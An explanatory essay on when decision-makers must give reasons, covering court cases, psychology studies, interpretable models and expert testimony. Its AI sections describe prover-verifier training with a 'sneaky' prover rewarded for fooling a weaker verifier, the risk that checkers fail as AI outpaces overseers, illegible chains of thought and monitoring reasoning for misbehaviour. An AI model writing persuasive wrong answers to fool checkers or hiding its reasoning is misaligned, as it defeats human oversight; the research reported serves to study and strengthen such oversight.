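*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gave agencies more freedom to decide how much to explain. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court said the study should have covered more of the effects of drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of such studies. Some limit is sensible, because a judge can always think of one more effect to investigate,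 but agencies now have more room to leave out the effects that would be most awkward to discuss.

### Canadian experts must show their expertise

Canadian judges used to defer to specialised officials partly because they presumed those officials were experts. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials have to demonstrate their expertise in the reasons they give. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple who turned out to be Russian spies. Most people born in Canada are citizens, but the law makes an exception for children of foreign diplomats and of some other employees of foreign governments. The official in charge of citizenship records applied this exception to Vavilov. The Court ruled in his favour because she hadn't addressed strong signs that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

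The Canadian court said that reasons don't have to be perfect and that judges should allow for a field's technical language, but that the reasons for a decision with severe consequences must reflect what is at stake. In England, high stakes can create a duty to give reasons, but in a 1991 planning case Lord Bridge rejected the idea that more important decisions need better reasons. He also feared that strict review would test officials' drafting skill instead of the substance of their reasoning. The Canadian approach carries more of that risk, since an official with real expertise may write badly.

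Jurors in England and the United States normally announce only "guilty" or "not guilty", even when the verdict could send someone to prison for decades. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted verdicts without reasons if the accused can still understand why the jury convicted him, for instance from the charges and the judge's questions to the jury. Taxquet could not understand this from the 32 yes-or-no questions his jury had answered, only four of which were about him.

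### What Europeans can ask about an automated decision

European Union data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them, but only if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the customer was entitled to know.

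The credit agency had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

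Suppose the agency says that the customer would have passed after one more year at the same address. The customer can assess at least part of this explanation, by checking whether the agency has the right address and by arguing that moving house is weak evidence of whether someone pays a phone bill. The agency can produce the explanation by changing the address history and running the system again, even if nobody knows why the system gives addresses so much weight. But many other changes might also have led to approval, and the agency could choose to mention the least embarrassing one.

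Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI. If an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, anyone seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may not have to include why the system produced its output. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, people may struggle to use it before then.

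### "In my judgment it fell short"

Suppose a researcher applies to a public body for a fellowship. A panel of experts rejects her, and their honest explanation is that they judged her proposal not good enough. That explanation would probably satisfy English law. In *Regina (Asha Foundation) v Millennium Commission* (2003), a charity that had been refused a grant wanted "meaningful" reasons, and the Court of Appeal held that the Commission needed only to say that it preferred other applications.

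An American federal agency would usually have to say a little more. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), an official had refused permission for a new bank because the banking services already in the area would make it uneconomic. The Supreme Court called this explanation curt but accepted it because it stated the reason for the decision. American judges are also wary of second-guessing academic judgments. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld a medical school's dismissal of a student for poor clinical performance. Seven doctors had assessed her, and only two thought she should graduate on time. The Court said that such a decision calls for an expert evaluation that doesn't fit easily into legal procedures. The school had, however, told her what was wrong with her work.

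| Who rejects the researcher | Is "it fell short" enough? |
|---|---|
| An English panel choosing between applicants | Probably, unless the result looks very strange |
| An American federal agency | Usually not, but one sentence giving the decisive ground may be |
| A Canadian public body that owes reasons | Probably not, if she made a central argument that it ignored |
| A computer in the EU, with no human involved | No, if the decision affects her seriously enough |

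Panel members who can't say why they rejected a proposal might still be able to tell the applicant more than "it fell short". They could follow the High Court's suggestion to the dental researchers' panel, which was to agree on criteria in advance and score each proposal against them. They might be unable to explain why they gave a proposal three out of five for originality and not four, but the applicant would know what to work on before applying again.

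## Does having to give reasons make decisions worse?

A panel that scores proposals against agreed criteria can explain its rejections more fully, but it may also fund different proposals. If the criteria miss what experienced reviewers notice in good work, the panel will choose worse research. This would be a legibility cost, the performance that a person or an AI system loses by having to decide in a way others can follow. Psychologists have claimed to find this loss in people who taste jam, remember faces or play golf. Other evidence suggests that giving reasons improves some decisions, including judges' sentences.

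### Jam, faces and golf

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who just tasted the jams largely agreed with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55), but those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with them (0.11). In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and analysing their reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion.

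According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the analysis probably drew students' attention to features that were easy to notice but mattered little. A student who can't describe a flavour may write about lumps instead, and then rate the jam by them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also found that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later.

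But the experts in the jam study also analysed the jams. They were trained tasters who had scored each jam on qualities such as sweetness and aroma, and their ratings were the standard that the students fell short of. The study therefore suggests that analysis can mislead people who lack the vocabulary for it. This is a reason to worry about a new official who has to fill in a form, but it is poor evidence that analysis misleads experts.

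Faces are a harder case because hardly anyone has the vocabulary to describe them. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. In two experiments, those who described him were 22 and 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup, an effect the researchers called verbal overshadowing. Their samples were small, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiments in laboratories in ten countries. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, worked on a crossword for 20 minutes and then looked at eight photographs.

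Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber reduced correct identifications from a lineup by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). However, the organisers had accidentally reversed two steps of one of the original experiments, so people described the robber before doing a crossword instead of after. When 22 of the laboratories put the crossword first, so that people described the robber just before they saw the lineup, the reduction was 16 points (12 to 20).

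The effect is real and can be large, but it may not be entirely a loss of memory. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to say that he wasn't there, while those who hadn't were more likely to accuse someone else. Describing him may have made people more cautious. Caution could only hurt their accuracy because the robber was in every lineup, but in a real lineup it could keep a witness from accusing an innocent suspect.

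A study of golfers comes closer to testing expertise. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), Flegal and Anderson had 80 golfers practise a putt until they could sink it three times in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing what they had done, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. Live Science's *Golf Tip* reports that the golfers who described the putt needed twice as many attempts as the others to repeat their success, and that describing it impaired the skilled players most.

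However, these "skilled" players were of intermediate ability. The University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* suggests that professionals who are used to talking about their technique might suffer less. Toner and Moran, in *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, asked expert golfers to make conscious technical adjustments to their stroke. The timing of the stroke changed, but they holed as many putts as before. Similarly, in a 1996 experiment, regular wine drinkers without training became worse at recognising a wine after describing it, but trained experts did not.

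So having to give reasons seems to harm decisions most when people are more skilled than they can put into words. Many junior doctors are probably in that position, and the Flemish doctors, whose gut feelings became rarer with experience, may have been growing out of it.

The timing of the explanation also matters. The golfers and the witnesses had to perform right after giving their descriptions. A nurse who sits her patient back down and then writes in the chart has already made her decision, so the writing can't spoil it. The risk is greater for a radiologist who must complete a checklist before giving her opinion of a scan. Her hospital could reduce that risk by asking for her overall impression first.

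### Expecting to be asked

People who know they will have to explain a decision may decide differently. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under particular conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision, not just how it turned out.

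People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, as a junior doctor might when writing notes for a consultant with well-known opinions. When people find out only after making a decision that they must give reasons for it, they tend to defend it, as an official might when answering an unexpected complaint.

Even careful thought can make some judgments worse. In experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people predicted a student's grades from a useful fact, such as how many hours he studied, and several useless ones. Those who had to justify their predictions gave the useless facts more weight, apparently because they were trying hard to take everything into account. People who have to justify a choice also tend to prefer the option easiest to defend, such as a compromise between two extremes. Something similar happened with the jam, except that here people were worried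 about an audience.

### Judges who write before they decide

Spamann and Klöhn's judges, who were swayed by a defendant's character, wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) tested whether judges do better if they write their reasons before deciding. He gave 145 Chinese judges a case in which three men robbed a woman. She chased them in her car and hit their motorcycle, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in self-defence or committed manslaughter, and what sentence she deserved. Half of the judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day and that another court would deal with the bribery. The bribe was irrelevant to whether she had defended herself lawfully.

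Some judges decided immediately, some wrote down their reasons first, and some had to wait at least a minute before deciding. The table shows their average sentences in years, counting acquittals as zero.

| Before deciding, judges | No mention of a bribe | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing further | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| wrote their reasons | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| waited at least a minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

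Writing reasons removed about three-quarters of the bribe's effect, but it did not make judges ignore facts they ought to consider. In a second case, about a theft, a recent conviction was a legal ground for a longer sentence, and it added about a year whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. In the self-defence case, judges who wrote reasons were less confident in their decisions (64% on average, against 72%), though the bribe had affected them less.

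The evidence that writing reduced the effect is weak, because the groups had only about 24 judges each and the result was significant only at the 10% level. It is also doubtful how much the writing itself contributed, since a compulsory pause worked about as well (last row). However, the judges who paused took nearly five minutes in all and may have been composing reasons in their heads. If a pause is enough, a court can make its sentences less biased without requiring a written opinion, but the defendant would then have no written reasons to read.

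In the published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), Liu added an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, as many American judges delegate opinions to their law clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges influenced by facts they should have ignored may use various legal techniques to justify the result. A duty to give reasons is therefore more likely to improve a decision if the decision-maker writes the reasons herself while she can still change her mind.

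An irrelevant bribe clearly shouldn't lengthen a sentence, but it is harder to say what counts as a better decision when a legal rule leads to an unfair result. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on such cases, which earlier research on reason-giving had neglected. They tested whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule, and whether one departure influences their decision in a later case where the rule causes no unfairness.

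Liu's dissertation includes a case of this kind. A poor man was rushing his wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters had broken when he hit another man. The injured man spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the motorcyclist could easily pay. The law required full compensation. Judges who wrote their reasons before their verdict were more inclined to apply the law than judges who gave their verdict first.

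Liu treats this as deliberation overcoming impulse. The outcome was better for the injured man, but reducing the award might have been wiser. Judges may have found the rule easier to write down than their reasons for mercy, just as the students may have found lumps easier to describe than flavour. If so, judging decisions by how often people follow the rule will count the harm from favouring easily stated reasons as an improvement.

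### Do models that people can read predict worse?

Engineers long assumed that building AI systems involved a similar choice. A short list of rules is easy to follow, whereas a neural network may combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow. They thought the most accurate predictions required a neural network.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin attacked this assumption in a 2019 article that urged people to stop explaining "black box" models and use interpretable ones for high-stakes decisions. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its makers keep the calculation secret. Rudin and her colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best short list of rules and found one that predicts an arrest within two years if a person

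1. is male and aged 18 to 20, or
2. is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
3. has more than three prior offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. Rudin argues that this is common in tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. If the outcome depends partly on things nobody recorded, many different models will predict it about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple.

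A readable model can also reveal misleading patterns in the data. In the 1990s, researchers building models to predict deaths from pneumonia found that one had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent those patients home. The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it might have learned the same thing, or something worse, without anyone noticing.

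Rudin's argument is strong for risk scores like these, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to sell a court a secret formula. It is much weaker for images and text. A single pixel in a scan has no meaning that a rule could use, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a letter or prove a theorem. For these tasks, researchers have mostly stopped trying to make the whole model readable and instead try to make its answers easy to check.

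### Writing for a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to solve primary-school maths problems, rewarding only the right answer. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times in different ways, and later its written solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*.

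Kirchner and colleagues wanted a model to write solutions that a less capable checker could rely on, which requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the model solves every problem correctly and the checker accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution that any model of the same kind could write. A checker that accepts everything can satisfy completeness but not soundness. Real models satisfy neither perfectly, so the researchers aimed to get close.

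The researchers trained two models against each other. The "verifier", a smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using problems with known answers. The "prover", a larger model, earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and the verifiers became harder to fool.

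By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than the original model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

The verifier was a stand-in for a human reader, so the gap between the two models matters. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to follow. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but the researchers suspect that some checkers are too weak to verify a solution, however clearly the prover writes it. If they are right, this method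 may stop working once an AI system is far enough ahead of the people who check it.

The method also works only for tasks where a written argument can support the answer. Kirchner and colleagues mention face recognition as a task where it can't, so verbal overshadowing has a counterpart in AI. Even when an AI system identifies a robber correctly, there may be no written argument that would let a weaker reader check the match.

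### Work it out first, explain it later

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the loss in accuracy, because their prover used the same text to work out its answer and to present it. A mathematician doesn't have to think in the form of a finished proof. The researchers suggested training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite its reasoning for a reader.

Kim and Lee (2026) took up this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness alone, then leave it unchanged and train a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. Because the translator is supposed to keep the solver's answer, accuracy need not fall. But if the translator can't make a correct answer checkable, a user has to reject it or take it on trust, so some of the tradeoff between accuracy and checkability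 may remain.

The arrangement also resembles a judge who has a clerk write the opinion. Having to explain the decision can't make it worse, because the clerk does the explaining, but the judge misses the chance to discover that she can't justify it in writing. Liu found that this kind of delegation reinforced bias. A translator trained only on whether its text passes the check could learn to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, so the checker has to train on wrong solutions written to fool it. Even an argument that passes every check may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

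Since 2025, many of the most capable language models have written out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers have had to decide how readable to keep that reasoning. In its January 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that an earlier version, trained mainly to get right answers, wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, and kept it even though it slightly reduced the model's performance.

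Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) provides more mixed evidence. Many of the models he tested produced passages that neither people nor other AI systems could follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. When he made a model rely on only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when he had a model answer the same question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were no less accurate. The model may have needed the passages it wrote in a given attempt, even if it could have written them more clearly.

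Developers may also be able to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared large models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason at length. A smaller model could match a larger one's performance, and its longer reasoning made misbehaviour easier for an observer to detect, but it used more computation overall. That might suit a hospital that needs a few hundred difficult diagnoses a day, but perhaps not a company that answers millions of routine questions.

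### When the cost is worth paying

Suppose a hospital can choose between two systems for reading scans. The opaque one gives only its conclusion. The readable one is two percentage points less accurate but shows its grounds in a form that a radiologist can check. Radiologists review every result and correct any mistake they find. If a system makes e errors and reviewers catch a proportion c of them, e × (1 − c) errors remain. The readable system is better if

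e(readable) × (1 − c(readable)) < e(opaque) × (1 − c(opaque))

Assume radiologists catch 10% of the opaque system's errors and 50% of the readable system's. The table shows the results for 10,000 scans, first with two ordinary systems and then with two much better ones.

| System | Accuracy | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, opaque | 95% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
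| Ordinary, readable | 93% | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| Excellent, opaque | 99.5% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Excellent, readable | 97.5% | 250 | 125 | 125 |

With the ordinary systems, the hospital should choose the readable one, even though it is two points less accurate. It makes 200 more errors, but the radiologists catch 300 more, so 100 fewer reach patients. With the excellent systems, the readable one is again two points less accurate, but 80 more errors reach patients. It would be the better choice only if the radiologists caught more than 82% of its errors, on scans that are probably difficult for them too.

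The first result depends on the radiologists rarely overturning correct results. The readable system would lose its advantage if they also overturned just over 1% of its 9,300 correct results and none of the opaque system's. Doctors who find a correct but surprising explanation hard to believe could easily overturn that many.

The hospital can do this calculation only if it learns which readings were wrong, for example from later biopsies. A court choosing between two sentencing systems has no such check, so it could count how often judges overrule each system but not how often they are right to do so.

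## When is "I cannot explain it" an excuse?

When nobody can count a decision-maker's errors, a reviewer has to rely on the reasons the decision-maker gives. An official who says her judgment rests on experience she can't put into words gives the reviewer nothing to check, so the claim protects her from review whether or not she has the experience.

Suppose a licensing office makes 100 decisions, of which 90 are honest and ten are favours for friends. In 30 of the honest ones, the official can't say what the deciding factor was. If "I can't explain it" leads to a closer look, officials doing favours will invent reasons instead, and nearly all the unexplained decisions will be honest. If that answer ends the inquiry, officials can use it to cover all ten favours, and a quarter of the unexplained decisions (10 of 40) will be corrupt. Kahneman and Klein were right that we learn little about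 an expert's skill from her silence, but only as long as she gains nothing by keeping silent.

### Professions and their secrets

In 1970 the sociologists Jamous and Peloille built a theory of the professions around this incentive, after studying reforms of French university hospitals. *Autonomy, evidence and intuition* (Traynor, Boland and Buus, 2010) explains that Jamous and Peloille divided work into "technicality", which people can set down as rules, and "indeterminacy", which takes judgment. Professions have a high ratio of indeterminacy to technicality, which helps them keep control of their work. A profession that describes its work as following published rules invites managers to check whether it followed them. But if it claims that everything depends on judgment, a rival group can claim equally good judgment, so the safest position is somewhere in between.

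The theory implies that low-status groups will favour written rules and elites will resist them. Traynor (2009), in *Indeterminacy and technicality revisited*, finds roughly this pattern in the response to evidence-based medicine. A relatively low-status medical speciality first promoted it, and nurses were keener than doctors to formalise their work. But elites may also have more experience, and so more skill that the rules would leave out. They would then resist even if they had no interest in protecting themselves.

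Traynor and colleagues listened to 26 nurses in London discuss how they made decisions. One called it "quite dangerous" to base a clinical decision on intuition, but then said that instinct sharpens with experience and isn't just "a floaty feeling". The groups accepted guidelines and research but treated their own experience as the final authority, which made their decisions hard for outsiders to criticise. But the researchers were studying how nurses talk, and a nurse with real skill would probably talk the same way. Critics had complained in 1977 that it was unclear whether Jamous and Peloille's ratio described professionals' work or only their rhetoric. Some of the uncertainty is certainly in the work. Champy argues in *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?* that some situations are irreducibly uncertain and need a particular type of professionalism.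 A profession's interest in mystique is a reason to test its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### The Federal Reserve in court

Montagu Norman, who ran the Bank of England between the wars, reputedly lived by the motto "never explain, never excuse". In *Fed's Road Toward Greater Transparency*, Bernanke (2008), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that many central bankers of Norman's time expected policy to be less effective if outsiders glimpsed their inner workings.

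The economist Karl Brunner attacked this tradition in 1981. In a passage that Goodfriend (1986) quotes in *Monetary Mystique*, he described central banking as an "esoteric art" marked by "an inherent impossibility to articulate its insights", so that outsiders could only trust the initiated. Brunner also noticed that central bankers seemed to acquire this knowledge automatically on appointment, which is a good reason for suspicion because tacit skill comes from practice. In the St. Louis Fed interview *Commentary on Monetary Economies* (1978), he had pointed out that policy institutions have little reason to change their habits when other people bear the consequences of their misjudgments.

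In March 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, requested the records of two recent meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve group that sets monetary policy. At the time, the committee waited about 90 days before publishing its instructions to its traders. Merrill sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which required agencies to justify keeping a document secret.

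The committee's only public defence of the delay had been a short list of reasons. Now its officials had to make their case in sworn statements, and they had plenty to say. They argued that early publication would enrich large speculators, cause markets to misread the committee's intentions, tie its hands, and make interest rates jump when it wanted them to move gradually. They also put a price on disclosure. If the sharper swings led investors to demand an extra 0.08% interest on the government's $350 billion of marketable debt, the cost would be

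0.0008 × $350 billion = $280 million a year

Goodfriend, an economist at one of the Federal Reserve's own regional banks, thought secrecy was more likely to raise this cost. Traders guess what the committee is doing anyway, and if secrecy makes their guesses worse, buying government bonds becomes riskier for them. Officials had said that outsiders might misunderstand the "terms of art" in the instructions, and he replied that the committee could write more clearly. He accepted that hiding its very short-term trades might save money. Secrecy might also protect the committee from political pressure, though he added that secrecy made this impossible to verify. Issing (2012) reports in *Central Banks* that Brunner had feared the opposite, that mystique would leave monetary policy open to almost limitless political exploitation.

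Svensson, in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, calls Goodfriend's critique devastating, but the committee had already won the case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the committee could delay publication slightly if immediate release would do significant harm. Merrill then submitted statements from six experts, including Milton Friedman, who thought disclosure would be beneficial. In 1981 the trial judge decided that this was a dispute about economic theory, which he lacked the expertise to settle, so he deferred to the committee. The committee's claim to expertise thus helped it delay outside checks on that expertise. It had also stopped keeping detailed minutes in May 1976, two months after losing the first round, though it had kept them since 1936.

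Most of what the committee withheld was not tacit at all. Its instructions were already in writing, and its officials could explain their reasons for secrecy once a court required them to. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which people could share but don't. The way the committee moved from economic data to an interest rate may have been tacit, but Goodfriend argued that after decades of practice it must have been following some systematic procedure, whether or not anyone had published it. In 1993 the economist John Taylor found that a simple formula closely matched its decisions from 1987 to 1992:

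interest rate = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here p is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. With inflation at 3% and output 1% above trend, the formula gives a rate of 6%. The committee had not been using this formula, so Taylor had done for central bankers what Goldberg did for clinicians. The actual rate departed from the formula when the Federal Reserve eased policy after the 1987 stock market crash, an exception that is easy to explain.

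On 4 February 1994 the committee for the first time announced a policy change on the day it made it. The economist Eric Swanson reported in 2006 that financial markets and forecasters had become better at predicting the committee's interest rate since the late 1980s, and that its announcements surprised them less. Their forecasts of growth and inflation had not improved as much, which suggests that greater openness explains some of the improvement. But the committee became more open in several steps, so the study can't isolate the effect of the 1994 announcement. An official who had predicted turmoil might have pointed to the sharp fall in bond prices that year, but the committee also doubled its interest rate within twelve months, which could explain the fall.

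Policy can be predictable and still be bad. Issing, a former chief economist of the European Central Bank, writes that transparency became "a kind of mantra" for central banks, but they lost much of their reputation in the financial crisis.

### A detective's hunch

In October 1963, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden noticed two men on a street corner. He had been a detective for 35 years but couldn't say exactly what had drawn his attention, only that they "didn't look right". He watched for at least ten minutes as they took turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. Suspecting that they were planning a robbery, he stopped and searched them, and found two guns. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld the search but said that officers must be able to point to specific facts, because "inarticulate hunches" are not enough.

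The rule allowed McFadden to choose whom to watch on a hunch. He needed facts only once he put his hands on someone, and by then his hunch had led him to some. This is much like Van den Bruel and colleagues' advice to examine a child more carefully after a gut feeling. The rule is sensible because watching a man in the street is a small intrusion, much smaller than searching him.

But the Court also told judges to give weight to the inferences an officer's experience led him to draw from the facts, and it is hard to challenge an officer who says that his experience made an ordinary fact suspicious. *All of the Mysticism of Police Expertise* (2012) traces the Court's logic to New York, which had passed a stop-and-frisk law in 1964. In *The Judicial Presumption of Police Expertise*, Lvovsky (2017) shows that deference had spread well beyond searches by then. Judges accepted officers as expert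 witnesses on criminals' habits, and even upheld vaguely worded criminal laws, reasoning that a trained officer's judgment would prevent arbitrary arrests. Lvovsky argues that judges had come to believe in police expertise and were not merely looking for a convenient way to give the police more power. They believed in it partly because, in trials and other dealings with officers, they so often heard the police's own account of it.

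Judges who don't analyse the components of police officers' "so-called expertise" may be approving racial bias, according to a court opinion quoted in the American Judges Association's *When is Deference to Police Expertise Abdication of Judicial Responsibility?* (2016). The police in that case kept no records that could have rebutted the suspicion of bias.

New York City police officers had to fill in a form after each stop. In 2016 Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff used these forms to study stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon. In more than 40% of these stops, the chance of finding one was below 1%. If officers had made only the 6% of stops most likely to turn up a weapon, they would still have found most of the weapons. A score based on just three items on the form, one of them a suspicious bulge, worked nearly as well as the full statistical model. Some officers may have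 been excellent at spotting hidden guns, but as a group they stopped many people for reasons that had almost no predictive value.

A reputation for expertise can also be a burden. Lvovsky has since argued that it doesn't always protect the police from criticism, and Lawfare's *Should Judges Defer to Police Expertise?* describes a trial in which the defence lawyer praised an undercover detective's skill. If an officer claims to notice what other people miss, a lawyer can ask why he missed something himself.

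### "Because I say so" from the witness box

American judges are stricter with expert witnesses in civil cases. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

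*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst, killing a passenger, and an engineer blamed a defect because he hadn't found at least two of the four signs of misuse he looked for. The tyre was bald in places, and he couldn't say whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony, but it didn't require every expert to have a theory. It mentioned a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours, and suggested asking whether others in the field would accept how the tester had prepared. A court could learn more by asking the tester to identify odours from unlabelled bottles.

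Some judges continued to admit weak testimony and leave its reliability to the jury. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required anyone offering an expert to show that the expert's opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable method, reliably applied. Under the Bolam test, by contrast, peers can often defend a doctor simply by accepting what she did.

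### The examiners who never made mistakes

For most of the twentieth century, fingerprint examiners testified that they were certain of their matches, and some claimed their method had an error rate of zero. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three examiners working for the FBI agreed on the match, as did a court-appointed expert. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified the print as another man's.

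Fingerprint examiners do have a skill that novices lack. In a 2011 experiment by Jason Tangen and colleagues, novices wrongly matched 55% of similar-looking prints from different people, compared with less than 1% for qualified examiners. In another study that year, Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners, who wrongly matched about 0.1% of the pairs from different fingers and missed 7.5% of the true matches. A presidential advisory council calculated in 2016 that, allowing for chance, the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on Ulery's study and 1 in 18 based on a smaller one. These are good results for comparing smudged prints. The examiners knew more about fingerprints than they could explain, but they overestimated their own accuracy. When the committee that drafts the rules of evidence amended Rule 702, it advised forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty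 if their method is subjective.

### Telling a skill from a shield

A reviewer can't observe an expert's skill directly, but she can ask for evidence that a skilled person could easily provide and others would struggle to fake.

The most useful check on a judgment that an expert can't explain is whether other experts reach the same answer without knowing the first one. The examiners who confirmed the mistaken Mayfield fingerprint match knew that a colleague had already made it. Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, but said it was the mistaken Mayfield pair. Four of the five changed their answer. In Ulery's study, where examiners worked alone, a second examiner's independent answer would have exposed every false match.

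A panel that judges research can take the same test. In 2014 the organisers of a computer science conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which agreed on 74% of them. That sounds respectable, but each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 62%. A common measure of agreement beyond chance is

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.3

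where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The reviewers shared some sense of quality, but not enough for a rejected author to put much faith in a single committee's verdict. High agreement would not have proved them right either, since experts with the same training can share the same mistake.

Records made before the outcome is known help to expose shared mistakes. Such records allowed Van den Bruel and colleagues to count the Flemish doctors' false alarms. The records need not be published right away. The Federal Reserve's committee could have sealed its predictions and published them a year later without helping speculators.

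Someone with a real skill can usually explain part of it. McFadden couldn't say what had first caught his eye, but he could describe the next ten minutes in detail. An expert who can't explain any of her judgment can still sort cases, for example by saying which of two patients worries her more. Such abilities are weaker evidence of skill than a record of results, because a fluent person can always produce a plausible partial explanation.

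Finally, the expert should be willing to take a test. Refusing doesn't prove fraud, because the test may be badly designed or she may be too busy, and a rating panel's judgments can't be checked against a later event. But a profession that rejects every test without suggesting a better one is asking people to trust it without evidence it could have provided. Experts who do well on all these points probably also have the stable cues and prompt feedback that skilled intuition depends on.

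### Reasons learned by heart

Demanding explanations from everyone also has a drawback, because people learn what to say. Penalosa (2016), a former federal officer who later worked in criminal defence, writes that he was trained to recite boilerplate and still sees the same phrases in report after report. He believes officers use them to construct grounds for suspicion after the fact. An officer who searches someone on a hunch has an incentive to do this, since an honest report would lose the case.

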